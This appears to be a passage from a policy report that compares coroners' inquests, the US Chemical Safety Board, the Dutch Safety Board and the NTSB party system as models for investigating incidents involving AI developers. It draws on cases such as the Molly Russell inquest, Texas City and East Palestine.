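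Meta argued that data protection law prevented it from handing over some of the material. On 18 February 2022 Walker ordered the company to explain what its algorithms had shown Molly and how they chose it, and to disclose research as well as posts from private accounts that she had saved or liked. Meta then produced the equivalent of 36,000 pages. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell*, an account by the family's solicitors, says they could not read it all before the hearing due in April, and the inquest moved to September. The firm's *A family's battle against the tech giants* says that even then, over 1,200 posts reached the family less than a month beforehand. Pinterest had sent its records promptly and all at once, in a format that showed each image, when Molly saw it and whether she had saved it or only paused on it. Leigh Day was acting for one side, but its praise for Pinterest, which was also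 under scrutiny, makes its complaint about Meta more credible.

Meta and Pinterest wanted their executives to give evidence by video link from the United States, but the coroner, Walker, ordered them to come to London (1 Crown Office Row, *Coroner in Molly Russell inquest rules that Meta and Pinterest must send executives*, 2022).

The two witnesses differed on whether their platforms had been safe for Molly, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family set up. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Shown an email that had offered her "10 depression pins you might like", Hoffman said it contained material the company would not want anyone to spend much time with. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, said the content Molly had viewed on Instagram was safe, and that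 such posts were often a cry for help. The court heard that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A child psychiatrist testified to losing sleep after reviewing the self-harm material.

Walker concluded that self-harm had caused Molly's death while she was depressed and suffering "the negative effects of on-line content". The conclusion named no company and could not decide liability, so the family overstated its legal effect when they said afterwards that platforms had been "formally held responsible" for a child's death. But Walker did set out a chain of causes in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. The algorithms could produce "binge periods" of images and text, some of which Molly had not asked for, and the harmful material had probably contributed to her death "in a more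 than minimal way".

He sent the report on 13 October 2022 to the government's culture secretary, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. It raised six concerns:

- no separation between adults and children
- no age checks when users signed up
- no control of content by age
- algorithms that supplied content together with adverts
- no way for parents to see or control what a child viewed
- no way to link a child's account to a parent's

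Walker then recommended that the government consider a new law and an independent regulator, although the rule is that coroners leave remedies to others. He also invited the companies to consider regulating themselves.

Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), the official page, records replies from all five recipients. In its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest promised to do five things by the end of 2023: limit how much depressive content teenagers saw, remove jokes and artwork about self-harm, hire an outside service to test its moderation, consult mental health experts, and keep working on age checks. An outsider could check the first three, at least in part. The last is a very small commitment. Pinterest also acknowledged that teenagers could still reach the same content as adults, except for advertising, so it had not accepted the coroner's first concern.

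Meta's nine-page reply, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022), mostly listed tools the company already had, including default private accounts for under-18s, prompts to switch topic, and supervision features for parents. Meta said it was testing or exploring several others and hoped to launch some in Britain "soon", but it gave no dates. By law, a reply should include a timetable for any action the recipient proposes, but Walker had no power to send Meta's reply back.

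Twitter responded in February 2023, after an extension. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) points out that the company had not been an interested person and so had not been able to consider the evidence. Twitter argued that keeping teenagers and adults on one platform gave adults a chance to support a teenager in distress. A firm that has attended the hearing has less excuse for a general answer, which is a good reason to include every likely recipient from the start.

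The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2022) said the case showed why it mattered to hold platforms to account. It already had an Online Safety Bill before Parliament, so the idea of regulation did not come from the coroner. In LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'*, Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the replies "underwhelming and unsurprising" and singled out Meta's.

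### Keeping a dead child's data

The struggle over Molly's records changed the law on evidence. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), ministers proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, share information with coroners without a company's consent. They also wanted Ofcom to write expert reports for inquests, because the industry is technical and changes quickly. Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand information from companies when a coroner is investigating a child's death, including what the child saw, how an algorithm came to show it, and whether the child shared it, enlarged it or paused on it.

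The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a way to stop companies deleting records before a coroner can obtain them. Since 30 September 2025, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to ask Ofcom for a data preservation notice. The company must keep what it holds on the child for a year, and the coroner can extend that by up to six months at a time. The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding social media use* urges coroners to apply early, even when unsure the data matters, because some companies delete accounts quickly.

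Coroners have used the new notices much more than the older power. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counts 119 preservation requests up to 29 May 2026, and companies complied with all of them. Coroners had made only 13 requests for the data itself since April 2024, and companies supplied at least part of it each time. Those 13 requests probably involve fewer than 13 deaths, because Ofcom seems to count each service separately. All four requests from 2024 came from one coroner's district in the same month and concerned four services. Ofcom had issued no expert reports.

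The case of Julian "Jools" Sweeney shows what can happen without such help. He died in April 2022, aged 14, and the final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. A police officer had asked TikTok for data, but TikTok wanted a court order, which the officer could not get because no serious crime was suspected. Julian's mother, Ellen Roome, kept investigating and commissioned expert reports, which were highly critical of the police work. Doughty Street Chambers recount that the High Court ordered a fresh inquest in the summer of 2026, partly because of the gaps in the evidence about social media. TikTok did not oppose the application and confirmed that it still had some of the data. The coroner could have used Schedule 5 to request the data for the first inquest.

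Roome also campaigned for "Jools' Law", now section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Coroners will have to notify Ofcom of the death of any child aged 5 to 17, unless they have no duty to investigate it or decide that the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom will then order services to keep the data for an initial six months. The section was not yet in force that summer.

None of these preservation rules helps when an adult dies. They also apply mainly to services regulated by the Online Safety Act, which Parliament designed around social networks and search engines. A coroner seeking a chatbot's records would first have to ask Ofcom whether the Act covers the chatbot. If it does not, the coroner can still use Schedule 5 to order the developer to hand over the records, unless the developer has deleted them or foreign law prevents it.

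### Deaths involving chatbots

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died by suicide in May 2025. *The Guardian*'s *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way to take his life* (2026) reported on the inquest in Winchester the following March, which heard that Luca had asked ChatGPT about suicide a few hours before he died. A detective told the court that users could get round ChatGPT's prompt to seek help, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*. OpenAI said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct people to support.

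Investigators can read a user's conversation with a chatbot on the user's phone, but only OpenAI can tell them whether its systems had flagged the conversation, whether its staff had tested for that way round the safeguard, and how many other teenagers had used it. Prevention depends on these facts. By early December 2026, no coroner in England and Wales seems to have put such questions to an AI developer in a published prevention report. OpenAI therefore made its statement without a 56-day deadline or a requirement to give a timetable.

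An inquest in Canada may go further. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest in March but has not yet set a date. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that it will look at how the mental health and public safety systems worked together and how the killer obtained guns. It will also examine the part AI played. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* says that OpenAI had reportedly banned one of the killer's ChatGPT accounts for breaking its rules but had not told the police.

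That raises a question for the inquest about what people at the company decided and why. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out such questions. A coroner can ask them, although a Canadian coroner may struggle to compel testimony from a witness who stays in California.

### How far an inquest would get with an AI system

Coroners can open a company's decisions to public questioning, which no invited investigator has yet managed. The Russell family's lawyer questioned a Meta executive in open court over two days. Hoffman admitted that Pinterest had been unsafe, which was more direct than anything in the company's written reply. Nobody outside OpenAI has questioned its managers in public about why they restarted the cyber tests in July.

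However, inquests vary greatly in quality. Molly Russell's took nearly five years, and a specialist legal team went through thousands of posts. Julian Sweeney's final hearing lasted less than half an hour. The law was much the same in both cases, and a lot seems to have depended on what the family and its lawyers could find out for themselves. An AI developer's records would be harder to read than an Instagram feed, so inquests would probably vary even more in quality.

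Coroners have no engineers of their own. They can appoint experts and ask Ofcom for a report, but there has been no such report in more than two years, which suggests that coroners do not yet routinely ask for one. The Chief Coroner sensibly advises them to consider asking for a description of how a recommender system works instead of its code, which most courts could not interpret. But the description would come from the company. Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of its own incidents, and a coroner who had received the first version in a signed statement would have had little means of spotting the mistake.

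Each inquest also concerns a particular death, and nobody has a duty to look at several together. If ten coroners each hear about a conversation with the same model, each may treat it as a sad and unusual case. Academics at three universities run the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a searchable database of prevention reports. It can help people see a pattern, but it can only include dangers that a coroner has already noticed and written down.

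A coroner also has no reason to hear about a user who had the same conversation, attempted suicide and survived. That person could describe how the chatbot's answers affected them, an account that an inquest cannot get from someone who has died.

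## The US Chemical Safety Board: an investigator that cannot punish

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) employs full-time accident investigators, unlike a coroner. They can trace a fault from a broken gauge to a spending decision at head office, and compare it with faults at other plants. The board cannot fine anyone, shut a plant or write safety rules. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, modeled on the NTSB, but did not fund it until 1998.

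### What the law provides

The statute, reproduced in full in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, provides for five members with technical standing in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or toxicology. The president appoints them for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and may remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Two agencies already regulated chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with pollution. Congress gave neither any authority over the board's staff or reports. No agency can require the board to get its approval before sending a report to Congress, and courts cannot review the reports. The board is therefore free to criticise the regulators.

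The board's investigators can enter the site of a serious accident, take samples and inspect files. They can subpoena witnesses and documents, and order a company that handles extremely hazardous substances to answer questions in writing. Employees and their representatives have a right to take part in inspections. If a company refuses to hand something over, the government must ask a court to enforce the demand.

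Nobody may use the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a suit for damages. This protects companies less than it seems to, because the ban covers what the board writes but not the emails and maintenance records behind it, and does not mention criminal trials or regulators' fines. The same statute makes the board's records, apart from trade secrets, available to the EPA, the Department of Labor, Congress and the public. A company's lawyer could fairly warn staff that evidence they give the board may reach someone with the power to punish them.

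The EPA and the labor secretary must answer the board's recommendations within 180 days, and must give reasons if they decline to act. Companies have no such duty. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that Yenkin-Majestic did not answer the board's letters after its resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, exploded in 2021. The board sent one of those letters after the company had pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the explosion.

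### From the first report to the vote

An investigation now starts with a report from the company. A plant's owner or operator has eight hours to tell the board about a chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* (2025). California gives AI developers 15 days to report most incidents. Congress told the board in 1990 to write its reporting rule, but the board did so only in 2020, after a court ordered it to.

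By February 2026 the board had received 609 reports, 92 of them involving deaths. With fewer than 50 employees, it can investigate only a few of these in full. It publishes short summaries of others, including their probable causes, which can reveal a pattern. In Safety+Health's *‘Safety can’t depend on a badge color’* (2026), board member Sylvia Johnson draws on several accidents in which contract workers opened the wrong piece of equipment.

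The board's investigation of the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows the later stages. On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a unit that raised the octane level of petrol. They overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people and injured about 180. According to the chronology that the board's chairman attached to *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, investigators arrived the next day but did not enter the damaged unit until 1 April.

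Investigators have to preserve a wrecked plant as evidence, which takes time. A chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026 and killed 11 workers. Work to dismantle the tank and preserve evidence was still going on in November, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). Paper records matter just as much. Investigators in that case learned that an inspection contractor had called the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026).

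At Texas City, the board published findings during its investigation. Within three days of the explosion, its investigators pointed out the danger of placing work trailers close to running units. All 15 victims had been in or near trailers, some only 121 feet from the source of the release. In October 2005, 17 months before its final report, the board urged the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, to write new guidance on where to put trailers.

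The immediate causes were in the control room and the equipment. An operator kept a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into the tower. The tower's level instrument showed less than nine feet and falling when the true level was rising towards 158 feet. Managers knew the instrument needed repair but had put off the work until after the restart. Operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

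A liability investigation could have stopped at the closed valve and the postponed repair, but the board also looked at why the refinery was in that condition. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007) recounts that BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries in 1999. Texas City then cut the number of control-room operators for the area from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. BP's own audits had warned executives in London about the refinery since 2002.

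BP published its own report in December 2005. According to CBS News, it blamed managers at the refinery but found "no evidence of anyone consciously or intentionally" putting others at risk. BP may well have been right about intentions, but the board found failures at every level of the corporation, not just at the refinery. A company that sets the scope of its own inquiry has an obvious reason not to investigate its head office. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood left out decisions by OpenAI's staff.

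The investigators interviewed 370 witnesses, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and wrote a 335-page report. The investigation had cost over $2 million by early 2007. On 20 March 2007 the board's members approved the report by five votes to none at a public meeting in Texas City, attended by more than 200 people. The board made 26 recommendations to nine recipients and has since closed all but one as successfully dealt with, according to the CSB. It recommended that OSHA inspect refineries more, which OSHA would have been unlikely to say about itself. It also recommended that OSHA make companies assess the safety effects of mergers and budget cuts.

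BP had no formal place in the investigation, unlike a company that the NTSB admits as a party. It supplied documents and interviews voluntarily, but it knew that the board could issue subpoenas. A company can ask the board to keep trade secrets confidential, and the board usually shows it a draft so that it can point out factual errors. The company cannot redact the findings. BP cooperated even though OSHA was also investigating it. In September 2005 OSHA fined BP $21.3 million for more than 300 wilful violations.

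### The Baker panel: company money on public terms

In August 2005, five months into the investigation, the CSB issued its first urgent recommendation. It can issue one before finishing an investigation if it sees an imminent hazard. The refinery had suffered two more serious accidents since March. The CSB (2005) called on BP's global board of directors to commission and pay for an independent panel on safety at all five of BP's North American refineries.

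The board also specified what would make the panel independent. According to the CSB's full text, BP was to give the panel full access to company records and employees and choose a chair from outside the company. The members were to include employee representatives and experts from other dangerous fields, such as nuclear energy and space exploration. The panel was to publish its report within 12 months.

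BP chose the panel's members and consulted the United Steelworkers union about them. The chair was James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The other ten included a retired admiral who had run the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a former CSB member, the union's monitor of refinery safety, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems. BP paid each member $100,000, according to NBC News' *BP names panel to probe deadly plant explosion*.

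The panel's charter limited BP's use of that influence. Merritt (2005), in *Statement of CSB Chairman Carolyn W. Merritt*, noted that only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. Members had to disclose any serious conflict of interest publicly. The panel alone decided the final text, and BP could only comment and ask for factual corrections.

The panel took about 15 months. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) describes interviews with more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke to the panel's staff without a BP lawyer or a union official in the room, and could stay anonymous. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior refinery managers and corporate executives. The panel also ran an anonymous survey, which 7,451 of 10,298 workers completed.

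Its technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Whiting, Indiana, they found pressure next to the valves that protect a tower from bursting, where there should have been none. Operators had recorded the problem at seven of the eight valves in their quarterly logs for two years. BP corrected it quickly after the consultants raised it. People who had only interviewed executives and read policies would probably have missed the problem.

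The panel's access had limits. No witness spoke under oath. BP withheld personnel files, some emails, a few documents it called sensitive, and documents it said were legally privileged. The panel's staff had no means to challenge the privilege claim. At Texas City, BP asked the panel to rely on an audit already required by a settlement with OSHA, and the panel agreed on condition that the panel's consultants could observe the audit and do extra work. Under its charter, the panel also could not assign blame or duplicate the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion.

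Even so, the panel sharply criticized the company that had paid for its work, and found serious weaknesses at all five refineries. BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its plants were safe, but most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicles, so injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The panel made ten recommendations, and asked BP to hire an independent monitor who would report to its board of directors every year for five years. BP said it would adopt the recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*.

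The arrangement resembles OpenAI's outside inquiry of 2026, since in both cases the company picked the people. The terms were very different.

| | Baker panel | OpenAI's outside inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | BP chose and paid the members, but could not remove them | OpenAI chose the investigators; METR took no fee but accepted free credits |
| Scope | Five refineries and head office, as the CSB had asked | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
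| Evidence | Wide access for over a year; BP withheld some documents | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site |
| Published text | The panel decided | OpenAI could redact it |

BP had much less room to set easy terms because the CSB had already published demanding ones. Its members voted on whether BP's plan was acceptable and would vote again on the result. The CSB also continued its own investigation, so if the panel's report had been weak, the CSB would have published a stronger one two months later. When the panel finished, Merritt called its work "thorough, independent, and credible". BP could still have refused, since the recommendation was not binding, and few companies face as much pressure as BP did after 15 people died at a single site. But a company can pay for a rigorous inquiry if someone else sets the terms, and no public body was in a position to set them for OpenAI.

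### Transocean and the disputed subpoenas

Unlike BP at Texas City, Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, did not cooperate with the CSB. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Over the following year, the CSB sent Transocean five subpoenas for written answers and records, including the company's internal investigation. Transocean refused to comply fully, arguing that the board had no authority over the accident.

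The dispute was over two phrases in the 1990 law. The board may investigate releases into the air from a "stationary source", and Transocean said a floating rig with engines was not stationary. The law also bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB can investigate, and Transocean said the incident was an oil spill.

The courts rejected both points. Judge Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, wrote for the appeals court that the rig used its thrusters to stay in one place above the well. And the board was investigating the gas that escaped and exploded before the oil spill. The vote was two to one, according to Moure-Eraso (2014) in *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*. In March 2015 the full court declined by a narrow margin to rehear the case, Law360 reported.

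Transocean lost at every stage but delayed complying for a long time. A district judge ordered it to comply in March 2013, and in July the appeals court refused to suspend that order. By then the company had resisted for nearly three years, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013). The board published the first two volumes of its report in June 2014 and the last in 2016, six years after the explosion.

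An AI developer could easily copy this tactic if a law tied the investigator's authority to words such as "deployed" or "released". The dispute over the EU's research exemption is already of this kind. Legislators could leave less room for the argument by basing the investigator's authority on the harm done, whatever the system was doing at the time.

### Backlogs, quarrels and empty seats

The board caused some of its own delays. The EPA's inspector general, who also audits the CSB, reported in 2013 that the board was not completing investigations promptly. Its members were also quarrelling. At a public meeting in January 2015, Moure-Eraso and one colleague outvoted a third member to strengthen the chair's control of the agency and close three unfinished investigations. The inspector general had also found that Moure-Eraso and senior staff had used private email accounts for official business.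 Moure-Eraso resigned that March, after members of Congress from both parties called on him to do so.

The board then had the opposite problem of too few members to disagree. From May 2020 until early 2022, Katherine Lemos was the only member. One political appointee ran the staff and cast the only vote on their reports, which a five-member board is supposed to prevent. Old investigations piled up, and in July 2021 a group of 22 labour, environmental and scientific organisations questioned whether the board could still do its job in a letter to Lemos, *Recommendations for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2021).

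New members and staff later turned this round. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board eyes ‘tomorrow’s successes’ after a ‘good year’* (2024) reported that the board had largely cleared its backlog by October 2024. The board's recent investigations have been quicker than the one at Texas City. In August 2026 it issued its final report on a fatal gas explosion at a US Steel plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, a year after the accident.

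However, the board is short of members again. Catherine Sandoval resigned in July 2025, leaving two members, chair Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) says this left the agency without a quorum, though it has kept publishing final reports. Both members' terms end in February 2027. The CSB still listed only these two in November 2026, so the board could soon have no members unless the Senate confirms someone.

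### Six attempts to close the board

Trump's White House has proposed abolishing the board in six budget requests over two terms, most recently in April 2026. Congress has refused each time so far. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, it gave the board $14 million. That was $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The House had proposed $8.2 million.

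The White House argues that the board is an unnecessary expense and duplicates other agencies' work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* contrasts this with the view of safety professionals, who value the board's expertise. The agencies' work does overlap to some extent, since OSHA and the EPA often send people to the same sites, but they go to enforce their own rules. At Texas City, OSHA fined BP for breaking its rules, while the board's report also covered how OSHA had enforced them.

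The board's budget is small beside the damage from a major accident. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) reports that a June 2025 explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, caused $95 million in property damage alone, by Shell's estimate. Preventing one such explosion every six years would save more than the board's budget. Owens says that the board more than pays for itself, which is plausible but hard to prove because nobody can count the explosions it has prevented.

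Congress tried in 1990 to protect the board from this kind of pressure by barring officials from requiring it to clear budget requests before sending them to Congress. That protection evidently doesn't help much when the president wants to eliminate the agency. For fiscal 2026 the board itself asked for zero dollars, in line with the president's plan, The Spokesman-Review reported. Owens defended the agency's work in a video that same June.

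In May 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would cut the board's budget for fiscal 2027 by more than 41%, to roughly $8 million. At a public meeting in June the board discussed its investigations but did not mention the bill or the latest closure request, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says* (2026). The board was still issuing safety material in November. The companies it investigates do not appoint it, pay it or edit its reports, but it still depends every year on politicians who may prefer to close it.

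### One board for many sectors: the Netherlands

The Dutch Safety Board is a permanent investigator that covers transport, industry, health care, defence and many other fields. It replaced a transport safety board in 2005, after two disasters that no permanent investigator covered. A fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, killing 23 people, and a café fire in Volendam killed 14 young people the following New Year. The government had to set up a temporary commission for each. The board decides what to investigate, except where the law requires an investigation, as it does for certain transport accidents.

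Transocean's argument would be harder to use against such a board, because the board's authority does not depend on whether something is a "stationary source". The board has also been able to investigate digital failures without waiting for a new law. It investigated the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which issued security certificates for Dutch government websites, and later examined automated driving and then attacks that exploited a flaw in software from the American company Citrix. Dutch law also keeps witnesses' statements to the board out of evidence in court, whereas American law excludes only what the CSB itself writes.

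A general board has its own drawbacks. It needs outside specialists for unfamiliar subjects, and AI incidents would have to compete with train crashes and hospital errors for its investigators' time. The wider range of cases may also be an advantage, since a board that investigates only AI could go for months without a serious case and lose its staff or funding. The Dutch board cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations either, and its power to demand evidence does not extend to a developer's offices in San Francisco. An American board with the same broad remit could demand records from OpenAI or Anthropic directly, though Congress would have to fund it every year.

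## The party system: involved firms as participants

The NTSB usually gives the firm involved in an accident the formal role that BP lacked at Texas City. When a train derails or a pipeline ruptures, the operator can become a party to the investigation. Its engineers help NTSB investigators gather facts that may damage their employer, but they have no vote on the cause. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency needs this help because it has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents a year, roughly 2,000 of them in aviation. It also needs people who know how the equipment should have worked, and most of them work for the company that built or ran it.

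An investigator of AI incidents would have the same problem, probably more severely. Companies that develop automated driving have already been parties to NTSB investigations, and their conduct provides some evidence of how AI developers behave in that role.

### Who gets in

The NTSB's rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), give it different duties for different kinds of transport.

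| Accident | When the NTSB investigates |
|---|---|
| Rail | A death, substantial property damage, or any passenger train involved |
| Pipeline | A death, substantial property damage or significant harm to the environment |
| Road | Cases it selects, in cooperation with state or local authorities |
| Marine | Major casualties and some others, alone or jointly with the Coast Guard |

Because the agency can choose its road cases, it has been able to take up incidents with automated cars that injured nobody.

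The investigator-in-charge, who runs the case from day to day, picks the parties. A firm, public body or other organisation qualifies only if its staff, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply technical people who will help. Railroad unions often qualify because their members were driving the train. The federal regulator has a guaranteed place in aviation cases, as does the Coast Guard in shipping cases. In other cases, nobody has a right to join. Where practicable, a firm must send people who had no direct part in the accident.

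Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. Signatories agree not to withhold any relevant information from the agency and to follow its staff's directions. They certify that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation, and that they do not represent insurers or people claiming damages. They also promise that, in any later lawsuit, neither they nor their employer will claim legal privilege over records they received through the investigation.

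In an NTSB investigation, nobody in a legal position may represent a party, which keeps a company's lawyers out of the working groups. A witness may still bring one companion to an interview, who can be a lawyer. The companion may advise the witness but not add to the testimony or speak on the employer's behalf. People who represent claimants are also barred, which excludes lawyers for the dead and injured. A bereaved family can question the company's executives at an English inquest, but in an NTSB case it has to wait for the published evidence.

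### Shared facts and separate analysis

The investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each covering one aspect of the accident and led by an NTSB employee. A party can join only the groups where it has relevant expertise, and it must send its own specialists because the agency almost never accepts outside consultants. Group members tell the leader immediately about anything they find. Before leaving the scene, they all sign the group's notes, including any members who disagree, who write their objections in the notes. Members can later comment on the leader's draft factual report, but the leader does not need their agreement.

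The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings, according to FindLaw's text of the rules as of January 2025. The firm must identify any legally privileged material in those findings, and the NTSB then decides whether the investigation requires publishing it. The NTSB can also publish trade secrets needed to support a key finding, after giving the firm at least ten days' notice. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself which details in METR and Redwood's report were too valuable to publish.

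Until the board adopts its final report, parties may not give opinions on the cause in public, and they need permission to release facts. They may share information internally with staff who need it to fix a safety problem, but must tell the investigator-in-charge before making the improvement. Without this exception, a railroad could have to leave a faulty part in service for a year. An AI developer would need the same freedom. It would also need to keep a copy of the old system, because retraining would change the model that caused the accident.

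Once the group work is over, the firms have to leave, and NTSB staff analyse the facts without them. The board then decides the probable cause. Each party may submit written findings, a proposed cause and proposed recommendations, with copies to the other parties. A company can therefore argue its case as forcefully as it likes, but only in writing, and rivals who have seen the same evidence can read what it says.

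The agency can suspend or remove a party that withholds information, ignores instructions or disrupts the investigation. Fines are hardly a threat, since the maximum civil penalty in the 2022 rules was $1,850, but removal is more serious. When Tesla lost its party status in 2018, Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* noted that the company might no longer see some of the investigators' information before the public did.

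### What a party gains

That early view of the evidence is valuable to a firm that expects a lawsuit. Its engineers may examine a broken axle or a vehicle's log a year before the family's experts can. The certification bars them from taking part in order to prepare for litigation, but it also acknowledges that facts they learn may end up in litigation at the appropriate time. The rule therefore restricts the firm's reasons for taking part more than what it learns. An engineer who has spent six months on a case cannot forget it when the company's lawyers ask for help. The limits on sharing facts inside the firm also normally end when the fact-finding phase does.

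Parties also influence which facts the groups collect. A railroad's engineer who suggests testing the track but not the bearing breaks no rule and may be giving honest advice. The NTSB's group leader must know enough to notice what is missing, which is difficult if the agency invited the engineer because it lacked that knowledge.

These worries prompted the best-known study of the system, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), produced for the research organisation RAND. According to the study's master volume (RAND, 2000), Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, asked for a critical examination of the agency after several airline crashes had stretched its resources to the limit. The researchers interviewed people inside and outside the agency, surveyed its staff about their workload and skills, and reviewed past investigations and the lawsuits that follow crashes. They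 concluded that the party system has an inherent conflict of interest, because the firms most likely to supply experts are also the most likely to be sued. The conflict is greatest when a complex accident may involve a design fault, because that is when the agency most needs the manufacturer's help and the manufacturer has the most to lose.

RAND recommended that the NTSB keep the party process but strengthen it, and draw more on experts with no stake in the result, such as those in universities and government laboratories. It also called for fuller statements of causation, modern investigative methods, and better training and engineering facilities. This advice is sensible, but it rests on interviews and case histories, which can show that firms have a motive to steer an investigation but not how often they have succeeded.

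The study also covered only air accidents, and aviation has some protections that other fields lack. An airline, an aircraft maker, an engine maker and a pilots' union often take part in the same investigation, and each has a reason to expose a misleading claim by another. Large aircraft must carry flight recorders, which the NTSB reads in its own laboratory. By contrast, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists as a finding that there is no requirement to record how automated driving systems in cars operate. RAND's point about conflicts of interest therefore applies more strongly to an AI developer when no other party can read its logs. RAND's findings on staffing are 25 years old and transfer less well.

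### East Palestine

Norfolk Southern severely tested the party system after one of its freight trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. A wheel bearing had overheated and failed, and 38 cars left the track. Several tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastic. The railroad's contractors feared that the vinyl chloride had begun to react and could make a car explode. On 6 February, with the approval of the local fire chief commanding the response, they blew open five tank cars and burned the contents, sending a black cloud over the town.

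As a party, Norfolk Southern supplied records and technical staff, and it defended the burn throughout. It had an obvious stake in whether the burn was justified. In April 2024, two months before the NTSB announced its conclusions, the company agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action by residents and businesses.

The NTSB decided in June 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. Specialists from Oxy Vinyls, which had made the vinyl chloride, had not believed the dangerous reaction was under way, but the railroad and its contractors had failed to pass that view on to the fire chief. The board could establish this because Oxy Vinyls knew the chemistry and was willing to contradict the railroad.

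At the same meeting, Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, called Norfolk Southern's abuse of the party process "unprecedented and reprehensible". She said the company had repeatedly delayed or failed to provide information and had produced its own evidence outside the investigation. She also described a conversation with a senior executive that she and her staff had taken as a threat. Norfolk Southern replied that it had cooperated fully and behaved ethically, and still maintained that the burn had been the safest choice.

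Homendy was accusing a company that her own agency had supervised, and no outside body has ruled on who was right. But even on her account, the company did not get the finding it wanted. The episode is more troubling for what it suggests about the NTSB's ability to discipline parties. Homendy complained after the investigation was over, when removing the railroad could no longer achieve anything. Earlier, the NTSB needed the railroad's records and staff, so removing it for withholding them would have been an awkward punishment.

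### Tesla: removal and silence

Tesla had a difficult relationship with the NTSB before the NTSB removed it as a party. In 2016 a driver died near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's system for steering and controlling speed, drove into the side of a truck. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's log into readable figures, because only Tesla had the software. In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and to find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. At the time, Tesla checked this by sensing whether the driver's hands were moving the steering wheel.

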